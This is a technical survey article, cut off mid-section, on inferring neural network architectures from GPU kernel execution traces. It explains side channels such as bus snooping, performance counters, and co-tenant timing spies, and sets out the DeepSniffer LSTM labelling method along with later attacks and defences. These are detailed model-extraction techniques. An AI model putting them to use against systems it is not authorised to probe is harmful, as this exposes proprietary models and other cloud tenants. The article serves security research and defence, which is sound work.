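# Inferring neural network architecture from GPU kernel execution traces

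## Neural networks, GPU kernels and execution traces

Architecture inference from kernel traces is a computer security technique for working out a neural network's structure by observing the hardware that runs it. Neural networks often run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. A GPU runs the network as a long series of small programs called kernels. The time each kernel takes and the memory it reads and writes depend on the part of the network it computes. A kernel trace is a time-ordered record of the kernels in one run, with measurements for each. Security researchers call this kind of leak a side channel because information about the network escapes through timing and memory traffic rather than through its outputs.

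An observer tries to infer the architecture of the network under observation, called the target model, from the trace. The architecture consists of the network's layers and their order, connections and sizes. The best-known method comes from *DeepSniffer*, a paper that Hu, Liang and colleagues presented at the ASPLOS computer architecture conference in 2020. They adapted techniques from speech recognition because of how a GPU executes a layer.

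### Layers and the graph they form

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label, through a series of steps called layers. Each layer takes in an array of numbers, performs one kind of operation on it and passes the result on. In image networks, the array between two layers is called a feature map, and it has a height, a width and a number of channels (a colour photograph has three channels, for red, green and blue). Some layers contain weights, which are numbers learned during training, while others do fixed arithmetic.

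Hu and colleagues work with seven layer types, on the grounds that these can represent most of the leading image networks of the time.

| Layer type | Operation | Amount of data out |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | Slides small filters over the feature map | Depends on the number of filters and on how they move |
| Fully connected | Makes each output a weighted sum of all inputs | One number per neuron |
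| Batch normalisation | Rescales and shifts the values | Same as in |
| ReLU | Replaces negative values with zero | Same as in |
| Pooling | Summarises each small patch, for example by its maximum | Less than in |
| Addition | Adds two feature maps element by element | Same as one of the inputs |
| Concatenation | Joins several feature maps into one | Sum of the inputs |

Convolution needs more explanation because it causes most of the difficulties later. *Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) describes the arithmetic. A filter is a block of weights of size R × R × D, where D is the number of input channels. With 64 input channels, a 3 × 3 filter holds 576 weights. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the input value beneath it and adds the products, which gives one number. Sliding the filter across the whole input gives one output channel, so a layer has as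 many output channels as filters. The designer also chooses the stride, which is how far the filter moves at each step, and the padding, which is a border of zeros around the input.

A network's computational graph shows each layer as a point and each flow of data as an arrow. The graph of VGG, an older image network, is a chain. ResNet adds shortcuts that carry the output of an early layer ahead to an addition layer, which adds it to the output of a later layer. Inception splits into parallel branches that a concatenation layer joins.

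The GPU flattens the network's graph into a sequence. In the runs that Hu and colleagues recorded, an Inception block with eight layers on several branches ran one branch after another, always in an order that followed from the graph. Every run therefore has a layer sequence, which lists the layer types in the order they execute. The layer sequence of ResNet-34 begins with convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, pooling, convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU, convolution, batch normalisation, addition, ReLU.

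### From PyTorch code to kernels

In PyTorch, the software framework that Hu and colleagues used, a programmer writes the first three layers of that list as three lines of code. The line for the convolution sets the number of channels, the filter size, the stride and the padding, but it does not specify how the GPU should do the work.

PyTorch runs the network's layers in order. For the convolution, it calls cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network routines. It passes cuDNN the input, the filters, the stride and padding, the chosen algorithm and a scratch area in GPU memory. cuDNN then launches one or more kernels.

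*InferNet* (2023) defines a kernel as a function that many GPU threads execute at the same time. Machine-learning papers often also use the word for a convolution's filter. According to *Side Channel Attacks on GPUs* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2019), the GPU divides a kernel's threads into blocks, assigns the blocks to its processor cores, and runs the threads there in groups of typically 32. An outside observer sees little of this beyond each kernel starting, moving some data and ending.

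Batch normalisation runs after the convolution's last kernel. Its kernel reads the convolution's output feature map, rescales it and writes a new map of the same size. A ReLU kernel then reads that map and writes a third. If the convolution needed four kernels, the three lines of PyTorch would leave six entries in the trace.

None of the six shows which line it came from. This is a problem even for the people who own the network. *XSP* (2019), a paper on performance measurement, gives the example of a model whose slowest layer was the 208th, a convolution, and whose slowest kernel was named volta_scudnn_128x64_relu_interior_nn_v1. A developer could learn both facts from the profiling tools of the day, but not whether that kernel belonged to that layer. Researchers who needed to know inserted markers into the framework's source code by hand. The observer in *DeepSniffer* has no source code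 to mark and does not know what software the target runs.

### Why kernels and layers do not match one to one

The reference manual for NVIDIA's *cudnn_cnn Library* lists eight algorithms for computing the same convolution, one of which NVIDIA never implemented. Of the seven usable algorithms, three turn the convolution into a matrix multiplication (GEMM). The textbook way to do this is to stretch each patch of input into a column and each filter into a row, then multiply the two resulting matrices. Two other algorithms use the fast Fourier transform, and the last two use Winograd's method, which needs fewer multiplications for small filters. The Fourier and Winograd algorithms transform the data first and transform the result back afterwards, and they can spread this work over separate kernels.

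The library cannot use every algorithm on every layer. NVIDIA restricts the basic Winograd routine to 3 × 3 filters that move one step at a time (a stride of one), and its variant to 3 × 3 or 5 × 5 filters with the same stride. The plain Fourier routine also needs a stride of one, and a padded feature map no more than 256 wide or high. The first convolution in ResNet has 7 × 7 filters and a stride of two, which rules out all three. Most of the later convolutions have 3 × 3 filters and a stride of one, so they can use Winograd. Two layers of the same type in the same network can therefore produce quite different kernels in the trace. This makes the trace harder to interpret, but it also gives some information about a layer's sizes, because the choice of algorithm depends on them.

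The choice of algorithm can also change from one run to the next. PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2018, still maintained) describes an optional setting that times several algorithms for each new convolution size and uses the fastest for the rest of the session. Because timings vary slightly, a later run may select a different algorithm, even on the same machine. With the setting off, cuDNN picks the same algorithm each time. The stability of a target model's traces therefore depends partly on a setting that the model's owner controls.

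In *Neural Network Model Extraction Attacks in Edge Devices by Hearing Architectural Hints*, a 2019 preprint and the first version of the DeepSniffer work, Hu, Liang and colleagues report that a single convolution could become more than ten kernels, and that a typical network ran between 65 and 1,500 of them. Counting kernels therefore does not give the number of layers or the boundaries between them. Kernels from different layers can also look alike. Hu and colleagues single out batch normalisation, ReLU and some of the convolution kernels as having very similar measurements.

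These details are specific to older software. The 2019 experiments used CUDA 8, a version of NVIDIA's programming platform, and NVIDIA deprecated this whole set of convolution calls in cuDNN 9.0. The seven-way choice is a good guide to the systems measured in the early studies, but a weaker guide to a system set up today.

### The problem stated formally

Let $T$ be the number of kernels in the trace. For kernel $t$, the observer has a vector $X_t$ of measurements, such as the kernel's duration and the number of bytes it read and wrote. The input is the list $X = (X_1, \dots, X_T)$. The output should be the true layer sequence $L^* = (l_1, \dots, l_N)$, where each $l_i$ is one of the seven layer types. Unless a compiler has merged layers, each layer runs as at least one kernel, so $N \le T$, and usually $N < T$.

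Hu and colleagues define the task as finding a function $h$ whose prediction $h(X)$ is as close as possible to the true layer sequence $L^*$. They measure closeness by the number of layers one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn $h(X)$ into $L^*$. The observer knows neither $N$ nor which kernels belong to which layer.

In the small example above, $T = 6$ and $L^*$ = (convolution, batch normalisation, ReLU). To get from six vectors to three names, one has to cut the trace into consecutive groups and name each group. A trace of $T$ kernels can be cut in $2^{T-1}$ ways, which is 32 for six kernels. For 65 kernels, the low end of the range in the 2019 preprint, it is $2^{64}$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$. Each way of cutting the trace into $N$ groups then allows $7^N$ ways of naming them. There are too many candidates to try them all, so most have to be made implausible from the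 start. This can be done using the measurements on each kernel and the habits of network designers, who rarely put layers together in arbitrary order.

Speech recognition has the same form. The input is a long sequence of short sound frames, the output is a much shorter sequence of letters or words, and nothing in the sound marks where one word ends. Here too, the recogniser combines what each frame sounds like with what people are likely to say.

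### What counts as the architecture

Inferring an architecture means recovering its layer sequence, the connections between layers, and the layers' sizes. The layer sequence shows where an addition layer comes, for instance, but not which two earlier outputs it adds. The connections are trivial to infer for a chain like VGG, but not for ResNet or Inception. The sizes are the height, width and channels of each feature map, the filter size, stride and padding of each convolution, and the number of neurons in each fully connected layer. Hu and colleagues infer the sequence first, then the connections, then the sizes, and regard the sequence as the most fundamental.

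These methods recover a network's architecture but not its weights. Someone who inferred the architecture perfectly would still need data and computing time to train the network before it did anything useful. The term "hyper-parameters" can cause confusion about what is recovered, because Yan and colleagues use it for the architecture, while Hu and colleagues use it only for training settings such as the learning rate.

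One reason to hide an architecture is commercial. Finding a good one means training many candidates on the same data and comparing them, so a competitor who obtains the result saves that expense, as Yan and colleagues point out. This applies mainly to companies that design their own networks. A company that deploys an unmodified ResNet has a less valuable secret, which is the published design it picked.

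The other reason is that known attacks depend on knowing the architecture. Yan and colleagues describe several, including one that reconstructs the weights from a network's outputs and one that tests whether a given record was in the training data, and all of them assume that the attacker already knows the architecture. Knowing it also helps an attacker craft inputs that fool the target.

An attacker could try to infer the architecture from the network's answers alone, but this is slow and may not work. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the search for a seven-layer chain took 40 GPU-days, even though the number and types of layers were given. Two different networks may also give nearly the same answers to most queries, in which case the answers do little to distinguish them.

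### Before DeepSniffer

The first result on GPUs was modest. Naghibijouybari and colleagues, extending their 2018 conference paper, ran a spy program on the same GPU as a small neural network. The spy could read only its own performance counters, but the two programs competed for cache and memory, so the network's activity affected those readings. The researchers varied the input layer from 64 to 65,536 neurons, recorded ten runs at each size and trained simple classifiers to tell the sizes apart. The best classifier reached a precision of 88.6%, with a standard deviation of 13 points. The researchers call the attack a proof of concept, which seems right, since they tested it on a single benchmark program and it recovered only the size of the input layer.

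Two other groups got much further on hardware that is easier to read. *Reverse engineering convolutional neural networks through side-channel information leaks* (Hua, Zhang and Suh, 2018), whose method later papers call ReverseCNN, studied custom accelerator chips for convolutional networks. It used the pattern of memory accesses to work out which layer sizes were arithmetically possible. This left 24 possible structures for AlexNet, an early image network, and nine for the more intricate SqueezeNet, assuming that SqueezeNet's repeated modules were identical.

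In *Cache Telepathy*, Yan and colleagues did something similar on CPUs. Their attack works because machine-learning software on CPUs commonly turns both convolutions and fully connected layers into matrix multiplications, which the processor carries out block by block. A program on the same chip can use the shared cache to count the blocks, then work out the sizes of the matrices and, from those, the sizes of the layers. In an example from *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, the filter matrix measures 64 × 576 and the input has 64 channels. The layer therefore has 64 filters, each covering 576 / 64 = 9 positions, so the filters are 3 × 3.

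For VGG, this left 16 candidate architectures. The size of the initial search space is less certain. Yan and colleagues put it at more than $10^{35}$ in 2018, while *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* gives $5.4 \times 10^{12}$ for VGG-16. These totals depend on which designs one counts as possible, so the 16 is more informative. For ResNet-50, a much deeper network with shortcuts, the survey reports 512 remaining candidates.

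Both methods find the sizes first and deduce the layer types and connections from them, so errors in the sizes make those deductions wrong too. Hu and colleagues argue that this order fails on a GPU. A GPU may compute a convolution without using matrix multiplication. Yan and colleagues expected similar cache attacks to work against the Fourier and Winograd methods, but did not try them. The accelerator attack requires observing all the feature-map and weight data crossing the memory bus, but a GPU's caches keep some of that traffic on the chip.

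DeepSniffer reverses the order. Hu and colleagues first label the layers, using measurements that can be fairly rough, then look for the connections, and finally estimate the sizes, which they don't expect to get exactly right.

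## What a trace records and how it is obtained

DeepSniffer describes each kernel with five numbers, called kernel features: its duration, the amount of data it read, the amount it wrote, the ratio of its input to its output, and how far back in the trace its inputs came from. Hu and colleagues reason that data flow and the amount of arithmetic are most of what a single kernel can reveal about its layer.

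### The five kernel features

Duration is the time from a kernel's launch to its completion, and it grows with the amount of arithmetic and memory traffic. A convolution can do hundreds of multiplications for every output value, while a ReLU does one comparison, so the convolution takes much longer to produce a feature map of the same size. Duration alone doesn't identify the operation, because a small convolution can take as long as a large ReLU.

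Read volume is the number of bytes a kernel fetches from the GPU's main memory. It excludes data the kernel finds in a cache, because that data never crosses the memory bus. In VGG11, ResNet18 and Inception, Hu and colleagues found that more than 98% of reads missed the cache in ReLU and addition layers, and more than 50% did in concatenation layers. The read volume of a ReLU is therefore almost exactly the size of its input feature map. A convolution reuses its filters and inputs many times, so its read volume is a poorer guide to its size.

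Write volume is the number of bytes a kernel sends back to memory, which the method treats as the size of its output.

The fourth feature, the ratio of input to output volume, is calculated by dividing the previous kernel's write volume by the current kernel's write volume. A pooling layer that halves the height and width of a feature map has a ratio of 4, while batch normalisation and ReLU have a ratio of 1. The calculation assumes that each kernel works on the output of the kernel just before it, which is often wrong in a network with branches.

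Kernel dependency distance covers those cases. Kernel $t$ depends on an earlier kernel $s$ if it reads data that $s$ wrote. The feature is the largest such distance:

$$\mathrm{kdd}_t = \max\{\,t - s : s < t \text{ and kernel } t \text{ reads the output of kernel } s\,\}$$

The distance is 1 throughout a simple chain, as long as each layer runs as one kernel. It is larger for an addition layer at the end of a shortcut, because one of the layer's two inputs was produced much earlier than the other. To compute the distance, an observer needs the memory addresses that each kernel read and wrote, not just the totals.

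The invented trace below covers the start of a small network in which a shortcut carries the output of a pooling layer past one convolution. After pooling, each feature map has 56 × 56 × 64 values of four bytes, or 0.80 MB. The last column gives the answer, which the observer has to infer.

| Kernel | Duration (µs) | Read (MB) | Written (MB) | Input/output ratio | Dependency distance | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
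| 1 | 20 | 3.20 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 1 | Pooling |
| 2 | 110 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 1 | Convolution |
| 3 | 9 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 1 | Batch normalisation |
| 4 | 12 | 1.59 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 3 | Addition |
| 5 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.0 | 1 | ReLU |

Three of the five kernels are fairly easy to identify. Kernel 1 shrinks its input to a quarter, as pooling does. Kernel 2 takes about twelve times as long as kernel 3 to write the same amount of data, which suggests a convolution. Kernel 4 reads twice as much as it writes and depends on a kernel three places back, so it is probably adding two feature maps. Its input/output ratio doesn't show this because only the output of kernel 3 is included as input.

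Kernels 3 and 5 are the hardest to label. Batch normalisation and ReLU look alike here too, so a labeller has to rely on their position in the sequence.

### What different observers can see

Not every observer can measure all five features, and some can see much more. The table ranks observers from least to best informed.

| What the observer sees | What it reveals |
|---|---|
| Timing only | When the GPU is busy, and sometimes when each kernel starts and ends |
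| Timing and memory traffic | Approximate sizes of feature maps and, with addresses, the connections between layers |
| Timing, memory traffic and cache counters | Also the data that kernels exchange through the caches |
| Kernel names or binaries | The operation each kernel performs, and often the algorithm it uses |

Another weakness of timing as evidence about architecture is that it can also depend on the input. *Telekine*, a 2020 paper on protecting cloud GPUs, showed that images from ImageNet could be sorted into the right classes using only the timing of GPU kernels. This demonstration leaked information about inputs, not architectures, but it means that two runs of the same network may differ in timing.

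Hu and colleagues place two versions of DeepSniffer on the second level. An observer without memory addresses has the first four features and can reconstruct only chains. Addresses add the fifth feature and make it possible to reconstruct networks with shortcuts and branches as well. Neither version needs the contents of memory, so encrypting the data would not stop either one as long as the addresses stayed readable.

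The largest step is up to the fourth level, where a kernel's name or machine code identifies the operation fairly directly. At lower levels, an observer must infer the operation from its side effects.

### Hermes: identifying kernels by their code

In *Hermes Attack* (2020), Zhu, Cheng and colleagues recorded traffic on the PCIe bus, which the CPU uses to send the GPU each kernel's machine code, the command to launch it, and the data it needs. The traffic does not include layer types, because the machine-learning framework handles those on the CPU. The researchers therefore ran a profiler on networks whose layers they knew, to find out which kernel ran for which layer, and stored the pairs in a lookup table keyed by the kernel's binary code. They could then look up a target model's kernels in the table.

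The kernel names in their TensorFlow setup show why names are more informative than timing. Batch normalisation ran as a kernel with "bn_fw_inf" in its name, and the ReLU kernel's name contained "scalar_max_op", since a ReLU takes the maximum of a value and zero. Names like these would make kernels 3 and 5 in the invented trace easy to tell apart. One convolution kernel was called "winograd3x3Kernel", which reveals the algorithm and filter size as well as the layer type.

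The launch commands also contained the memory addresses of each kernel's inputs and outputs, so Zhu and colleagues could connect the kernels into a graph. The arguments included filter sizes and strides. The weights also crossed the bus unencrypted, which let the researchers copy the whole network, not just its architecture.

The tests covered three networks (a small digit classifier, VGG16 and ResNet20) on three NVIDIA GPUs, the GT 730, GTX 1080 Ti and RTX 2080 Ti. Recording a single inference was enough to reconstruct a network, and the reconstruction took 5 to 17 minutes. Every copy had the same accuracy as its original, for example 93.59% for VGG16. The copies lacked dropout layers, which do nothing outside training. They also listed every activation function, such as ReLU, as a separate layer, even where the original code had made it a setting of another layer.

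This clean result depends on the lookup table, which contains only kernels the researchers have already seen, so an unfamiliar custom layer would have no entry. A new implementation of a familiar layer can also introduce new kernels, and the position of the arguments varied between GPUs. The test networks were also small. A VGG16 trained on ImageNet, at about 500 MB, produced slightly more traffic than the recording device could hold.

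### Four ways to obtain a trace

The simplest way to obtain a trace is to use a profiler, a tool that developers use to find out why a program is slow. GPUs contain performance counters for events such as memory reads and cache misses. On NVIDIA hardware, programs read these counters through an interface called CUPTI (*NVBleed*, 2025). A profiler can record the name, duration and memory traffic of every kernel, so it gives the most detailed trace. Profiling also has defensive uses. *ShadowScope* (2025) used CUPTI on a Tesla V100 and a GeForce RTX 4060 to record the timing, instruction counts and memory use of kernels. It turned these recordings into reference profiles, which a monitor can compare with later runs to look for signs of an attack.

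Someone who owns the machine can normally run a profiler, but an outsider usually can't, since profiling tends to require administrator rights.

Observing the buses requires physical access to the machine. The memory bus, between the GPU and its memory chips, carries the read and write traffic and the addresses. The PCIe bus carries the messages that start a kernel and report its completion, so an observer can work out how long the kernel ran. Hu and colleagues had in mind devices such as self-driving systems, where the buyer has the hardware. Extracting the architecture from one device would expose every other device that runs the same network.

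Electromagnetic measurement also requires access close to the hardware, but no connection to its buses. Electronic components emit weak radiation as they work. Hu and colleagues cite earlier demonstrations that these emissions reveal memory activity, and infer that an observer could use them to estimate read and write volumes, but not addresses. They did not take such measurements, but other researchers have used a GPU's magnetic field to label kernels.

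The fourth way is to run a second program on the same GPU, which requires no physical access. Cloud providers and universities often let several users share one GPU. The second program cannot observe another user's kernels directly, but it can measure how they affect its own speed. This method usually gives the least detailed record, but its access is the easiest to get.

### Emulated traces and real ones

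Hu and colleagues ran the networks on an NVIDIA K40 and took each kernel's duration, read volume and write volume from the GPU's performance counters, as a stand-in for observing a bus. The counters give totals, not addresses, so the dependency distances cannot have come from them alone.

This makes their inputs cleaner than a real observer's, because a profiler assigns each measurement to the right kernel. Someone watching a bus has to work out where one kernel ends and the next begins, may miss part of the traffic, and also picks up traffic from other programs. In *Hermes*, one inference produced millions of packets, of which only 1% to 2% were useful, and many arrived out of order. Hu and colleagues tested how their labeller coped with random noise in the features, but that noise leaves the number and order of the kernels intact, so the test doesn't cover missed kernels or misplaced boundaries.

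DeepSniffer's results therefore show what an observer could infer from nearly perfect measurements, but not that anyone could obtain such measurements through a memory bus. Zhu and colleagues come closest to showing this, since they recorded traffic on real hardware, but only on the PCIe bus.

The same limit applies to a 2022 follow-up by Wang, Zeng and colleagues, *Demystifying Arch-hints for Model Extraction*, which also used performance counters instead of a bus. It covers unified memory, in which the CPU and GPU share one address space. The system moves data to the GPU in small blocks, called pages, when a kernel first needs them, rather than copying all the data beforehand. If a page is missing, the GPU raises a page fault and waits.

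This makes two of DeepSniffer's features unreliable. A kernel's duration now includes time spent waiting for pages, which varies from run to run. The amount of data it reads from GPU memory no longer matches the size of its input, because some of the data comes from the CPU's memory and goes straight into the cache.

To find better measurements, Wang and colleagues ran one network ten times on a Titan RTX and compared eight candidates. They scored each candidate by dividing its variation between layers, which should be large, by its variation between repeated runs of the same layer, which should be small. They measured both variations as the standard deviation divided by the mean.

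| Measurement | Variation between layers | Variation between runs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 cache writes | 1.55 | 0.0017 | 873 |
| Amount of data moved from the CPU | 3.55 | 0.0081 | 437 |
| Time spent moving data | 3.58 | 0.012 | 294 |
| Time spent on page faults | 2.24 | 0.095 | 23 |
| Kernel duration | 1.81 | 0.11 | 17 |
| GPU memory writes | 1.56 | 0.22 | 6.8 |
| L2 cache reads | 1.71 | 0.46 | 3.7 |
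| GPU memory reads | 1.34 | 0.51 | 2.6 |

DeepSniffer's three directly measured features all rank in the lower half. The new page measurements rank higher because they depend on which data a layer touches for the first time. Convolutions and fully connected layers need weights that are still in the CPU's memory, so they cause both page faults and data movement. Pooling and addition layers have no weights but write to fresh output memory, so they cause only page faults. Batch normalisation and ReLU reuse memory already on the GPU and cause neither faults nor movement. For convolutions, the amount of data moved nearly equalled the size of the filters, which DeepSniffer's features don't show directly.

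Wang and colleagues trained a DeepSniffer-style labeller and tested it on eight networks, from AlexNet to ResNet101. With only the page-fault time or only the amount of data moved, it got about half of the layer sequence right. With all three page measurements it did considerably better, exceeding 80% on four of the simpler networks. Adding L2 reads and writes raised average accuracy to about 95%, mainly because the labeller could then tell batch normalisation from ReLU.

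The score is a rough guide because it rises with any variation between layers, including variation between two convolutions of different sizes, which does not help identify the layer type. Wang and colleagues also count L2 reads among the effective measurements, although these score lower than kernel duration, which they consider blurred. It is also uncertain how often the page measurements would be available. The researchers had to write their own unified-memory versions of the networks because they knew of no public ones. The faults come from touching data for the first time, so they should largely disappear after the first inference if everything fits in GPU memory.

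The study does show that a feature that is useful on one system can be poor on another. A labeller trained on DeepSniffer's five features has learned how one combination of hardware and software behaves.

### Spying from a program on the same GPU

Studies of shared GPUs, unlike these two, measure a real channel. Naghibijouybari and colleagues had already used one to estimate the size of an input layer. *Leaky DNN*, by Wei and colleagues (2020), went further and recovered layer types. By default, a GPU runs programs in turns rather than side by side. At every switch it saves one program's state and restores the other's, and the resulting delay depends on the kernel that was running. According to *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, the spy program in *Leaky DNN* had only ordinary user permissions and recovered the layers and their settings with 76.9%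 to 100% accuracy.

According to Wang and colleagues, *Leaky DNN* counted reads and writes to GPU memory and requests to the texture cache, a cache originally meant for graphics. It used a recurrent network to infer layer types from these counts. These measurements put the attack on the third level of the ranking, but they require access to performance counters, which ordinary users often can't read today.

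Three studies from 2026 avoid the counters and use only timing. Their records are much coarser than a kernel trace, and their main results concern the simpler task of recognising a network from a fixed list.

*TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, USENIX Security) measured the length of the turns. On the GPUs tested, a turn lasts at most about 2.1 milliseconds. The spy program does almost no work but runs for slightly longer than one turn, so the GPU interrupts it to let the other program run. The extra time that passes before the spy finishes is the length of the other program's turn. Repeating this thousands of times gives a sequence of turn lengths. One turn can contain many kernels, so the sequence does not show them individually.

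The researchers applied this to 20 image networks from the VGG, ResNet and ShuffleNet families during training in PyTorch. Training suits the method because it repeats the same work for a long time. They trained a classifier on each network's pattern, then tested it on new recordings. Its average F1 score on the RTX 2080 Ti, RTX 3080 and RTX 4090 was 94.4%. F1 combines precision (how often an identification is right) with recall (how many of a network's recordings the classifier finds), and random guessing among 20 networks would score about 5%. Training on different images hardly changed the result (94.0% against 94.8%).

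When Kim and colleagues ran one to three background programs on the RTX 4090, the classifier's average score fell to 85.9% if it had been trained with the same number of background programs, and to 67.7% if the number was different. The worst combination scored 50.2%. A spy on a busy shared machine can't control how many other programs are running, so the lower figures are probably closer to what it could expect there.

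Giving each user a separate part of the GPU does not fully prevent leaks. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature splits one GPU into as many as seven partitions, each with its own processor cores, memory and share of the L2 cache. *Behind Bars* (Gu, Levine and colleagues, USENIX Security) reports a leak between the partitions of an H100. Launching a kernel triggers a memory barrier, an operation that forces earlier memory accesses to finish in order. The barrier slightly delays certain memory reads in the other partitions, so a spy that keeps timing its own reads can tell when its neighbour is launching kernels.

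This is closer to a kernel trace, but still not one. Gu and colleagues took 15,000 measurements over three seconds, one every 0.2 milliseconds. One inference with GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small language model, launches about 19,000 kernels, so there is more than one launch per measurement. The spy therefore sees how densely the launches come, but not each kernel separately. That was enough to distinguish 20 language models with an F1 score of 94.3%, using 300 recordings of each and varied prompts. The recordings also revealed how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model had produced, to within one token in 97.4% of cases for GPT-Neo.

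The leak depends on the chip's generation. The researchers reproduced it on the H200, but on the older A30 and A100, launching a kernel does not trigger the barrier, so the attack fails. They assume the model handles one request at a time, which is plausible for someone renting a small partition but not for a large service. Other users' kernel launches also interfere, because the spy can't tell whose barrier it has detected.

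The third study, Motta's master's thesis *TEXAS*, combines two timing signals. One spy program measures delays in the GPU's texture units, which fetch image data, and another measures delays in a hardware path that copies data from main memory into a core's local memory. The programs would disturb each other if they ran together, so they run in separate sessions, and the target must do the same kind of work in both. A recurrent network with one branch per signal then classifies the pair of recordings.

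Motta tested 30 workloads on an RTX 4070, and smaller selections on an RTX 3050 and an RTX 5070. The workloads included image networks, language models, older recurrent networks, image generators and five cryptocurrency-mining algorithms. The classifier identified a workload's general category with an F1 above 0.90 on all three GPUs. For identifying the specific model, F1 ranged from 0.63 when the candidates had similar architectures to 0.96 when their architectures were clearly different. The classifier needed retraining for each GPU.

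The drop to 0.63 matters for architecture inference because a detailed trace should distinguish similar networks in particular. Motta also tried to estimate the number of convolution and pooling layers in image networks from the same delays. Even a correct count would not give the order of the layers, which DeepSniffer infers from the sequence of kernels.

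## Labelling kernels from their context

Many kernels can't be labelled correctly from their own features alone, even with all five. When Hu and colleagues trained a classifier to label kernels individually, it got about 30% wrong on average, and more than 50% wrong in deeper networks.

Kernels are hard to label mainly because batch normalisation, ReLU and some convolution kernels closely resemble one another. In the 2019 preprint, Hu and colleagues plotted kernels by their duration and by the ratios between their input and output data volumes. Many points from different layer types were too close together for any boundary to separate them cleanly.

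### What the neighbouring layers add

Network designers tend to order layers in similar ways. They rarely put a fully connected layer directly after a convolution, for example, because both are linear and two linear operations in a row can do no more than one. A typical block starts with a convolution or a fully connected layer, sometimes followed by batch normalisation, then a ReLU and possibly pooling. Hu and colleagues call these regularities inter-layer context.

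The order of layers in a network can be very regular. In ResNet-34, all 36 convolutions come directly before a batch normalisation, and all 16 additions come directly before a ReLU. The layer after a batch normalisation is harder to predict. It is a ReLU 17 times, an addition 16 times and a convolution three times.

Kernel 3 in the invented trace above shows how context can settle a label. It came after a convolution and before an addition, and its measurements fitted both batch normalisation and ReLU. Let $x$ be those measurements, $a$ the layer before and $b$ the layer after. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each label $l$:

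$$P(l \mid x, a, b) = \frac{P(x \mid l)\,P(l \mid a)\,P(b \mid l)}{\sum_{l'} P(x \mid l')\,P(l' \mid a)\,P(b \mid l')}$$

This assumes that a kernel's measurements depend only on its own layer, and that each layer type depends only on the one before it. The probabilities below are also invented. The other five layer types are left out because they fit the measurements badly.

| | Batch normalisation | ReLU |
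|---|---|---|
| How well the measurements fit, $P(x \mid l)$ | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| How often it follows a convolution, $P(l \mid a)$ | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| How often an addition follows it, $P(b \mid l)$ | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Product | 0.112 | 0.0084 |
| Probability | 93% | 7% |

ReLU is the better guess from the measurements alone, with a probability of 60%. Accounting for the convolution before the kernel makes batch normalisation 62.5% likely, and also accounting for the addition after the kernel raises this to 93%.

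Kernel 5 has almost the same measurements but follows an addition. Suppose that a ReLU comes after 90% of additions and batch normalisation after 5%. The products are 0.6 × 0.90 = 0.54 and 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, so kernel 5 has a 96% probability of being a ReLU. This label is correct, as is the different label given to the earlier kernel.

The example is easier than the real task because it assumes the neighbouring kernels' labels are known. In a real trace, those labels are also uncertain, and one layer may span several kernels, so the labeller has to compare whole sequences of labels.

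### The recurrent labeller

DeepSniffer uses a long short-term memory network (LSTM) instead of a table of probabilities like the one above. An LSTM is a type of recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence one step at a time and keeps a summary of the steps so far. From example traces, it learns what each layer's kernels look like and which layers tend to follow which.

At step $t$, the LSTM takes in the feature vector $X_t$ of one kernel, together with two lists of numbers from the previous step: its output $h_{t-1}$ and its memory $c_{t-1}$. A standard LSTM updates them as follows:

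$$f_t, i_t, o_t = \sigma(W_{f,i,o}\,[X_t, h_{t-1}] + b_{f,i,o}), \qquad g_t = \tanh(W_g\,[X_t, h_{t-1}] + b_g)$$

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists element by element. The first three lists act as gates. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old memory remains, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new content $g_t$ enters, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the memory reaches the output. Training sets the weights $W$ and $b$, so what the memory stores is learned rather than specified by hand. It would help if the memory stored, for instance, that a convolution has just ended or that a shortcut's addition is still to come.

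A final step converts $h_t$ into one score $z_k$ for each possible label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If batch normalisation scores 2, ReLU scores 1 and every other label scores very low, their probabilities are about 73% and 27%. The possible labels are the seven layer types and a blank, which means "no new label at this step" and lets several kernels count as one layer.

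Hu and colleagues describe the LSTM's probabilities at each step as depending on the current kernel and the earlier ones. At kernel 3, the LSTM could therefore use the convolution before it but not the addition after it. Later kernels can still affect the result, because a decoder picks the most probable sequence only after the LSTM has processed the whole trace.

The LSTM is small, with one hidden layer of 128 cells according to the preprint by Hu and colleagues, so $h_t$ and $c_t$ are lists of 128 numbers. A standard LSTM of that size has roughly 70,000 weights. The researchers trained it for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) with Adam, an optimisation method that adjusts the step size for each weight.

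A larger LSTM would probably not have helped much. *NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021), a study of defences, trained the same kind of labeller in five sizes and with three sets of features. The table gives the layer error rates on randomly generated networks that take ImageNet-sized images and were run on an RTX 3090.

| LSTM cells | Duration only | Duration and memory traffic | Also cache counters |
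|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0.178 | 0.027 | 0.002 |
| 96 | 0.291 | 0.035 | 0.000 |
| 128 | 0.292 | 0.044 | 0.001 |
| 256 | 0.283 | 0.031 | 0.004 |
| 512 | 0.303 | 0.036 | 0.003 |

Better measurements cut the error by a factor of at least 40, while making the LSTM eight times wider gave no useful improvement, so context evidently can't make up for poor features. These error rates are not comparable with DeepSniffer's, because Li and colleagues used compiled networks, in which batch normalisation and ReLU are normally merged into neighbouring layers. Their labeller therefore never had to distinguish between the two.

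*NeuroUnlock* (2022) and *DNN-Alias* (2023), two other papers on defences, also assume an attacker who trains an LSTM on traces of random networks.

### How much context helps

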